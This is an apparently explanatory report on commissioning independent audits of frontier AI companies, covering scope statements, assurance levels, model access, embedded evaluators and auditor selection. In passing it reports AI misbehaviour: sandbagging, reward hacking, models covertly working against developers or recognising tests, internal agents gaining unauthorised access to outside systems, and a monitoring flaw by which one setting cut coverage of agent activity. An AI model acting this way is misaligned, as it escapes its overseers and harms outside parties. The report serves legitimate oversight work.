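The case for a company-wide scope follows from the abstraction errors. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls on all frontier AI companies to let outsiders assess their systems, any significant incidents, and their practices in training, deployment, oversight and safeguards. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluation groups that would gain work from such a scope, but they are also well placed to know what narrow assessments miss.

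A narrow scope costs less, takes less time and tends to produce a definite answer. Charnock and colleagues note that every assessment inside a company takes up the time of its engineers, lawyers and security staff, and that few organisations are qualified to carry one out. A wider scope also exposes more trade secrets. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack a subset of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR still found several unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify agents' activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR judged that flaw far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

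That result is good evidence that narrow audits can find faults, but much weaker evidence that they can reassure anyone, because finding several faults in one part of a company's monitoring gives no reason to trust the rest.

Charnock and colleagues propose a middle course in which embedded evaluators would cover at least three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may have a narrow focus, provided that the audits together cover everything. Signatories of the open letter want several evaluators with different expertise in each company. Dividing the work makes sense, but someone has to check for gaps between the parts. For example, one auditor might examine a model and another the company's monitoring, while neither checks whether the monitoring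 covers that model.

A company with a limited budget could list all its models, products, internal uses and safety decisions, and have the auditor choose a few claims to examine from the riskiest areas. The published scope would include the whole list, with the unexamined parts marked. The audit would stay affordable, and readers could see how much of the company it covered.

### OpenAI's four pilots

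On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

| Assessor | Unit examined | Question |
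|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training, safety tests and internal use of selected models | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | What do these reveal that could help OpenAI monitor, debug and align a training run? |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Did the model misbehave in ways that existing tests and monitors missed? |
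| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | How well do they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |

(In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results. Reward hacking is what happens when the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly.)

Apollo's pilot comes closest to an audit. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo were to work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI adopted a version of Apollo's four claims as the subject of the work, which it divided into two stages.

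METR may set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a separate assessment of the company's monitoring. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a customer has little reason to treat it as an independent check.

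Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review that starts in early December. Transluce staff will see selected internal tests and use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. A favourable report would mean that OpenAI's tests are good at detecting misbehaviour, not that its models pass them. The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal models, so readers will learn only about released ones.

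NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes AI safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like" access for independent evaluators. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

#### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

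OpenAI rejects Meinke's account. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", as Faisal reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the four claims.

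The public statements do not show whether Meinke or Chen is right. Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, so part of their disagreement may be about what happens after the first stage. In its announcement, OpenAI promised "selected" models and training checkpoints for that stage, and "selected" could mean one model or ten. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could examine at most the claim about training, and only for part of one model's training. It would have almost no evidence for assessing the claim that models never attempted subversion in internal use.

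The parties might have avoided the dispute by agreeing on the minimum evidence needed to test each claim. The list of claims was broad, the list of access was loosely defined, and the announcement did not link each claim to the access needed to test it.

### A weak and a strong scope statement

Suppose that an invented developer wants an audit of the AI agents that write code and run experiments for its staff. A weak scope statement might read:

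> The auditor will review the safety of the company's AI agents in line with industry best practice, using selected systems and records that the company makes available.

This sounds broad, but the company can shrink it at any time by selecting less. "Industry best practice" is too vague to serve as a criterion, there are no dates, and a reader will probably assume that the auditor examined the agents sold to customers as well. A stronger statement takes up more space:

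| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Unit | All AI agents that employees use for research or engineering, the software that monitors them, and the staff who review its alerts |
| Risk | Unintended behaviour, in particular agents that bypass restrictions or interfere with monitoring |
| Period | Records from 1 January to 31 March 2027; tests from 5 April to 14 May 2027 |
| Coverage claim | The software monitored at least 99% of agent sessions. Minimum evidence: a complete list of sessions from the company's computing logs |
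| Detection claim | The software flags at least 90% of harmful test sessions. Minimum evidence: tests on the live system, designed by the auditor and unseen by the company |
| Response claim | Staff reviewed every serious alert within 24 hours. Minimum evidence: all alert records, and interviews with reviewers whom the auditor chooses |
| Further criterion | The section on internal use in the company's safety framework, in the version of 1 December 2026 |
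| Exclusions | Agents sold to customers; agents used by contractors; theft of model weights; computing hardware; deliberate misuse by employees; the training of the models |
| Validity | The conclusions lapse if the company replaces the monitoring software or moves more than a quarter of sessions to a new model |

The coverage and detection claims should be assessed together. If software flags 95% of the harmful sessions it monitors but monitors only 60% of all sessions, it catches about 57% of the harmful ones (0.95 × 0.60), assuming that monitored and unmonitored sessions are equally likely to be harmful. The company could still truthfully advertise the 95% figure. On the same assumption, software that meets the thresholds in the table catches at least 89% (0.99 × 0.90). The flaw that METR found at Anthropic was in coverage, so a test of detection alone would have missed it.

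The parties also need a procedure for changing the scope midway. Transluce's terms are a useful starting point: it may ask OpenAI for more access at any time, OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would go further and have the developer grant every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator. For the invented developer, the procedure might be:

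1. The auditor keeps a fifth of the working days free, and may spend them on any lead within the agreed unit and risk without asking the company.
2. Either side may propose a wider scope in writing. The company answers within three working days and gives specific reasons for any refusal.
3. The company cannot remove a claim or reduce the minimum evidence on its own. If evidence fails to arrive, the auditor reports the claim as "not assessed" and explains why.
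4. Either side may take a disagreement to the safety committee of the company's board.
5. If the auditor comes across a serious problem outside the scope, the auditor tells that committee at once.
6. The report lists every request, change and refusal, with its date and its effect on the conclusions.

Suppose that on 20 April the auditor notices that 8,000 of the 48,000 sessions in the computing logs come from contractors' accounts. Contractors are outside the scope, so the auditor asks in writing to include them. The company refuses because its agreement with the contractors' employer does not allow it to share their records. The auditor completes the work on the other 40,000 sessions and states in the report that contractors ran one session in six, that nobody assessed those sessions, and that the company declined a request to include them.

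## Choosing the depth of the audit and the access it needs

After fixing the scope, the parties have to decide how deep the audit will go. Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) so that readers can tell how deep an audit went.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AAL-1 audit, which gives "limited assurance", covers one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor uses several versions of the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to them. The auditor can also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and switch its safety filters on and off. The company supplies an organisation chart and written statements about training, and key staff explain who reports to whom. The auditor uses this access to run private tests for dangerous abilities and do some red-teaming.

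These methods can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of the safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out, differences between documented procedures and what staff do, and anything the company hides. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing through the API, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call this level of work an audit.

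AAL-2, or "moderate assurance", takes months at least and also covers the company's practices. The auditor sees some of the model's internals, samples of the training and test logs, records of past incidents, and the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe). The auditor also interviews staff from the safety, security, policy and product teams, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks whether the audited model is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

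An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gathered directly, whereas an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor can therefore catch negligence, cherry-picked test results and policies that staff ignore. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying, so they could miss secret training runs and sophisticated fraud. For example, an AAL-2 auditor might report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for the audited model.

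For AAL-3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for several years and brings in specialists. The auditor has full access to every model and to the training data, may examine any process or decision, and can read internal messages about safety and security. Automated tools monitor the models for changes and track the company's computing power. If the records account for nearly all of that power, the auditor could conclude that the company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. An audit at this level would uncover most concealment, but it might miss some if the company had tampered with the monitoring tools or the hardware.

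AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for readers who expect the company to cheat and to have plenty of resources to do so. Several independently selected teams inspect buildings at short notice, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs and confirm that a company kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities. Only entirely new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography, should defeat them. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

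The level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor. Each level also combines duration, access, methods and the auditor's independence, and an audit can reach a higher level on one of these than on another. For example, METR's three weeks inside Anthropic gave it a view of live systems that goes beyond AAL-1, but one person working for three weeks is well short of AAL-2. An audit report should therefore state the duration and the access as well as the level.

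### What the levels cost, and how far practice has got

| Level | Estimated cost | When it would be ready (forecast of January 2026) | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible | In use |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Companies had granted parts of the access, mostly for short periods |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon | Pilots gave far narrower access |
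| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | None of the year's pilots attempted it |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Automation could lower the costs, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for tests. Some specialist evidence is expensive by itself. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator who wanted to test models responsibly on serious, unpublished software flaws would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit or more.

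The forecast for AAL-2 looks too optimistic, despite real progress in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a separate review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the kind of document AAL-2 calls for. But the four-company assessment covered only one month, and a review of a company's report depends heavily on the company's own evidence.

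Work inside companies has also been brief. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but the two sides are still arguing about what Apollo may see. AAL-3 seems very unlikely in early 2027, because a company would have to open everything to an auditor whom somebody else pays.

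Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that "leading" could, for example, mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the industry, sees outside assessment as most valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability or when a company introduces a new kind of safeguard. These recommendations are compatible, since a developer could use AAL-1 for routine releases and commission AAL-2 when the risk rises sharply.

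A developer that expects to fall under the Illinois law should probably plan for AAL-2. The Illinois report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, and an AAL-1 auditor can't tell whether staff follow the written controls. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

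Black-box, grey-box and white-box access differ in how much of a model's inner workings an auditor can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending requests to a model and reading the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) or log-probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next word). White-box access lets the auditor see everything and also fine-tune the model (train it further).

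| Access | A claim it can support | What could still make the claim misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | "The model can do this task" or "the filters blocked these requests" | The model may have abilities that the auditor's requests did not bring out |
| Grey-box | "We found no internal sign that the model was holding back" | The signs may lie in parts of the model that the auditor could not see |
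| White-box | "The model failed the task even after we trained it to try" | Better training methods might succeed |

Black-box tests, like red-teaming, are much better at proving that something is possible than at ruling it out. A thousand failed cyberattacks might mean that the model lacks the skill, refused or was sandbagging, or that the auditor prompted it badly. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, removes refusal as an explanation. This requires only black-box access, so a company reluctant to show its model's internals can still make the tests much more informative.

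In April 2024, Apollo Research presented a joint paper on the limits of black-box tests, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Apollo wanted evaluators to establish both how a model behaves and why, because an explanation gives greater confidence that the model is safe. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also called for evaluations that look at the internals of general-purpose models to uncover hidden risks.

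The argument that enough varied tests can make up for not seeing inside the model is weaker now that models can notice when they are being tested, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May. A deceptive model could recognise the extra tests too.

Uuk recounts that METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected such deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. White-box access alone is not enough, because an auditor also needs methods to interpret the model's internals.

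#### "Appropriate" access under the EU code

The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues tried to make this concrete in their January paper with a scale of their own:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. They equate it with best practice.
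- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. They equate it with the state of the art.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or when the decision to release depends on the result. They equate it with more innovative processes.

These equivalences are the researchers' own reading of the code. Their levels (AL1 to AL3), which describe what an evaluator can see of a model, are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a system or a company.

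Even "black-box" has no settled meaning. Brundage and colleagues list logits, the raw scores from which log-probabilities are calculated, among the black-box access for AAL-1, whereas the January paper puts log-probabilities under grey-box. A contract that promises only "grey-box access" is likely to cause a dispute, so it's safer to list each type of access the auditor will get.

The time an auditor has matters as much as the type of access. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Even with full access, an auditor who has to report within five days will barely have time to design a fine-tuning experiment, let alone repeat it.

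### The case for working inside the company

The case for embedded evaluators starts from recent incidents that occurred during AI companies' internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing. Charnock and colleagues describe three incidents in which Anthropic's internal models reached the internet through badly configured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta reportedly had a similar incident in August. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

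Tests of a finished model come too late to catch such failures. If a developer built a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, the copy would soon go out of date because the real systems change constantly. The evaluators would also have trouble checking that the copy was faithful.

Working on site also makes it easier to follow up. During their six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood asked how the company had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first was too limited. Evaluators who already know the systems and have signed the paperwork can also start sooner after the next incident and test whether the company's fixes work under real conditions. Apollo Research adds that an outside group can develop expertise in detecting scheming and share it across several developers, none of which has a commercial reason to specialise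 in it.

The main argument against embedding is that it takes up the time of scarce evaluators. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to give up other research and pre-release tests to do this work. There is little reason to move a team into the developer's offices if the claim under audit concerns only how a public chatbot responds to requests. There is more reason to do so for claims about internal agents, training or staff decisions, because most of the evidence stays inside the company.

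Working in a company's offices doesn't guarantee evaluators deep access, however. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. OpenAI's pilots offer less. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

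OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. How much a limit on access matters depends on what the auditor is checking. Transluce can judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests without reading Slack, but an auditor checking whether staff follow the release procedure needs either to read those messages or to choose freely whom to interview, because a company can easily pre-approve only people who will give reassuring answers.

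### Protecting the company's secrets and the auditor's tests

Companies have good reasons to worry about deep access. A thief with the model weights could run the model without its safeguards. Even with grey-box access, an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Outside test environments can fail too. OpenAI has described a third-party test in which a configuration error connected its models to the public internet.

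Working on site removes some of these risks. The auditor doesn't need a login that works over the internet and could be stolen. The company can provide the computers, record what the auditor opens, give access only to relevant systems and inspect any notes before they leave the building. Charnock and colleagues point to patent lawsuits, in which the opposing side reads secret source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office, with every inspection logged and no copies taken away. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the banks they visit and have read-only access to the relevant systems.

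If some information is too sensitive to share with the whole audit team, a clean team can review it. In company mergers, this is a small group that sees confidential information but stays out of decisions in which that information would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, two members of the audit team could read the full training method on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement and tell their colleagues only whether it supports the claim. Nobody else on the audit team can check their judgement, so a clean team should have at least two members who understand the subject.

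Non-disclosure agreements and waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor address the risk that evaluators will pass on what they remember. With strict enough rules, embedded evaluators may be a smaller risk than the developer's own engineers, who can often move straight to a rival.

The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret. If the company sees them, it can train its next model on them, and the auditor would have to write new ones. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls for arrangements that protect both sides. Working on site can make the tests harder to keep secret, because a computer that records everything to prevent leaks also records the auditor's tests.

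A secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, could in principle solve both problems. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined. But Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems not in commercial use, and Charnock and colleagues add that such tools must become more efficient for very large computations. In 2027, it would be more realistic for the company to log which systems the auditor uses but not the content of the tests, and for the auditor to hold back some questions until the last days of the audit.

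### One claim, its evidence and its price

Suppose a developer wants to tell banks, "Before release, we ran all 40 of our cyberattack tests on the model you now use, and it solved only three." An auditor would have to check several things to verify this statement.

| What the sentence implies | Evidence | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves few tasks of this kind | The auditor's own tests through the API, with safety filters off | AAL-1 |
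| The company ran all 40 tests properly and left nothing out | The test logs, and a fresh run of a sample of the tests | AAL-2 |
| The model was not sandbagging | Tests that use access to the model's internals | AAL-2 |
| Banks use the same model that the company tested | A statistical comparison of the two | AAL-2 |

The lowest level that covers the whole sentence is AAL-2, at $1 million or more. A developer with $500,000 could commission an AAL-1 audit, but should advertise only that an outside auditor's standard tests found little ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it also wanted to say that it uses no stronger, untested model internally, the auditor would need a reliable account of all the developer's computing power. That requires AAL-3, which costs several million dollars a year and was not realistically for sale at the end of 2026. Without AAL-3, the auditor could still include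 the statement in the report, clearly marked as the company's own claim.

The developer should also ask how many of the 40 tests the auditor will rerun. Suppose a faulty tool made the model fail three of the original tests that it could have passed. If the auditor reruns 10 tests chosen at random and a rerun always exposes the fault, the chance of missing all three is about 41% (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38). With 20 tests, it falls to about 12%. Rerunning all 40 would remove this risk, and for a set this small the extra computing cost may be modest compared with the price of the audit.

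## Choosing an auditor for competence and published method

Once the scope and depth are settled, the commissioning party can look for a competent auditor. No official list of competent auditors for frontier AI exists yet, and a listing in California's planned registry will not be an endorsement. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told a workshop that the field had no clear framework for which outside evaluators to trust, and on which subjects. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, reports that businesses that use AI told the group they need independent assurance but can't reliably find it or judge its quality.

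*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes safety groups, startups and established contractors competing to become the trusted evaluators. There are also more unusual proposals: Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former adviser to President Trump wants the programmer John Carmack to step in.

### Kinds of provider

Brundage and colleagues list AI assessment companies and non-profits, law firms, accounting firms, security testers and government bodies as possible auditors or subcontractors. Academics and the firms that audit hiring software also do relevant work. Each kind has typical strengths and gaps, though individual organisations differ.

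| Provider | Can usually judge | Usually needs help to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | What a model can do, whether it misbehaves, and whether the developer's tests are any good | Whether staff across a large company followed its controls all year |
| Accounting and assurance firms | Whether controls exist and work, from samples of records and interviews | Whether a model is deliberately underperforming, or a weapons test is hard enough |
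| Security assessors | Whether an intruder could steal model weights or customer data | How a model behaves, and attacks specific to AI |
| Algorithm-audit firms | Whether a hiring or lending tool treats groups of people differently | Catastrophic risks, and models that only employees use |
| Law firms | Whether documents and decisions satisfy a statute | Whether the test results in those documents are sound |
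| Academics | Narrow specialist questions, and whether a new test measures what it should | Large volumes of company records, to a deadline |
| Government institutes | Risks that call for secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks | Commercial claims, which are seldom their job |

A candidate may also offer something less than an audit. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, early access to GPT-4, but the Center could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. The commissioning party should ask each candidate whether it will reach a conclusion against the criteria or only report test results.

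Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. A company-wide audit would therefore take an enormous team. For a narrower audit, the commissioning party can match each claim in the scope to a named member of the audit team who could recognise a wrong answer. A claim with no match needs another specialist or should come out of the scope.

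### Lead auditors and subcontractors

Few organisations have all the skills that a wide audit needs. Miles Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that auditors could form "dream teams" from an audit firm, a security-testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. (AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded, works on standards for audits and does not carry them out.)

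Brundage and colleagues recommend an arrangement in which a lead auditor coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit, from the scope to the report. The lead's contracts bind the specialists to the same duties it has, such as confidentiality. If the developer has hired a security tester separately, the lead still needs that tester's findings. Otherwise the security tester might check for ordinary theft and the AI specialists for dangerous behaviour, while nobody checks whether an attacker could corrupt the training data.

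A well-known firm could also win the contract and put its name on the report but leave the real work to a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, and cite research showing that required signatures improved results in financial auditing. That evidence may not fully apply to AI audits, because the partner who signs one may not understand the model tests the way an accountant understands company accounts. A simple check is to ask the person who will sign to explain, without the subcontractor in the room, how the most technical test works and what result would change the conclusion.

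Former employees of AI developers know where to look for problems, but their loyalties may be in doubt. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a specific technical task but not as lead auditors.

### Signs of a credible auditor

Past reports are the best evidence of how an auditor works. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how well public models do AI research. It is not an audit, but it sets a good example for auditors. It names 11 contributors, separates method from results and includes checks on how robust the findings are. An appendix covers how the team estimated the difficulty of the tasks. With these details, a reader who doubts the conclusion can tell where to start checking it.

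Many auditors have shared little about their methods or results. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) surveyed 152 people in or around algorithm auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their process, only seven provided any documentation and only four linked to results. Several said client agreements prevented them from sharing.

Every auditor whom more than one survey respondent named among the best had published at least one audit. This suggests that auditors can publish without losing their colleagues' respect. It doesn't prove that publishing makes auditors better, because people can hardly admire work they have never seen. The survey predates audits of frontier developers, and most respondents were in the United States.

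Cathy O'Neil was named most often. Her firm, ORCAA, had audited the hiring company HireVue. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of requiring a non-disclosure agreement to read the final report. A good auditor may therefore have few public reports because its clients restrict access to them. It could instead offer a redacted report or a former client willing to describe the work.

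A record of unwelcome findings is harder to fake than a list of clients. METR published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring after three weeks inside the company, which is some reason to trust METR. Ten favourable reports and no critical ones are a reason for some doubt, because it would be unusual for all ten clients to have been careful. In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the client did not make, so most experienced auditors should be able to recall a disagreement. The commissioning party can ask what the last one was about and whether the finding stayed in the report.

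A firm's expertise depends mostly on its staff, so the bid should name the people who will do the work and the days they are available. Technical skill in one area may also hide a gap in another. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance, and not how often a model writes vulnerable software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen has an interest in saying this because it sells evaluations, but a buyer can easily check whether a candidate's past tests covered either point.

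An auditor should publish its independence policy before it has a particular client to protect. The policy should cover fees, shareholdings, job moves and personal relationships, and require disclosure of conflicts, as the AEF-1 standard for AI evaluations does. Job moves and personal relationships matter a lot in such a small field. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. The timing counters the suspicion of a conflict during the investigation, but a policy published beforehand would have countered it better.

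Finally, the auditor will hold confidential information that attackers want. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. A candidate deserves some credit for reporting incidents like these, because an auditor that reports none may not be looking for them.

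### A method that others can repeat

In the 2022 survey, only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. About three-quarters assessed a system's accuracy and fairness, but only about half looked at the company's culture and engineering process, so two firms selling an "AI audit" could examine quite different things.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor, given the same access, to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. For an audit that combines model tests with a review of company practices, the method would have to include:

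- the version of the model, its settings, and the tools and filters around it
- the instructions that the auditor gave the model, and how much effort went into improving them
- the number of attempts at each task, and the rules for scoring them
- how the auditor chose records and interviewees, and what questions the auditor asked
- the criteria, the evidence left out, and the reasoning from evidence to conclusion.

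The number of attempts an auditor makes can reverse a finding, because a model may respond differently each time to the same request. Suppose a model completes a certain cyberattack in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an auditor who tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for an auditor who tries once. Unless both state how many attempts they made, they could truthfully report opposite results from the same test.

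Kim and colleagues have published a method for the organisational side of an audit. It includes a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each role, a rubric for rating both the process and its outcomes, and a report template. Another auditor could use these materials but would still need judgement, so two auditors might rate the same interview differently. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

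A method published before the bid is also harder to weaken later. A draft of AB 1405 (California Legislature, 2025) would have required auditors to file an operating procedure detailed enough for an outsider to assess whether their audits followed good practice. A commissioning party can ask for such a procedure in its tender.

#### Registering the plan in advance

Even with a published method, an auditor still has choices to make after the results come in. Under pre-registration, a common practice in the sciences, the auditor records the questions, measures and threshold for success before testing begins.

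Suppose the invented chatbot developer again claims that its model refuses at least 99% of 2,000 dangerous requests, but this time the model answers 28 of them. The refusal rate is 98.6%, so the claim fails. The developer objects that 12 of the 28 requests were ambiguous. If the auditor drops those 12, the model has answered 16 of 1,988, the rate rises to 99.2% and the claim holds. The objection may be fair, but nobody looked for ambiguous requests among those the model refused. A registered plan would have fixed the rule for exclusions beforehand, or at least shown readers that the auditor changed it afterwards.

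The plan need not be public while the audit is running. The auditor could deposit a dated copy with a lawyer, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone edits the text. The plan should also allow for unexpected findings. Brundage and colleagues want to leave room for loosely structured red-teaming. The report can label findings from that work as exploratory and keep them separate from the planned tests.

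#### Keeping some questions secret

An auditor can publish its method but keep the test questions secret, so that the developer can't train its next model on them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a test, the companies may be training on it. In biology, secrecy also matters because the answer key may contain dangerous information.

The developer should promise in the contract not to view, keep or train on the auditor's questions or the model's answers without consent. Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding "canary" data to the test material, which is distinctive text unlikely to appear anywhere else. If a later model can reproduce it, the test material probably got into the training data. An auditor can also mix old and new questions of similar difficulty. A model that gets, say, 92% of the old ones right but only 61% of the new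 ones was probably trained on the old ones.

Keeping test questions secret also hides bad ones, because outsiders can't spot errors in the answer key. The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing a few sample questions and the method for writing more, and by letting a second expert inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

### What an ISO certificate shows

The best-known formal credentials come from two international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation manages the AI it develops, provides or uses. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published on 7 July 2025, is for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. EVS's *New international standard sets rules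 for auditing AI management systems* (2025) says the aim is to ensure that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that work with AI.

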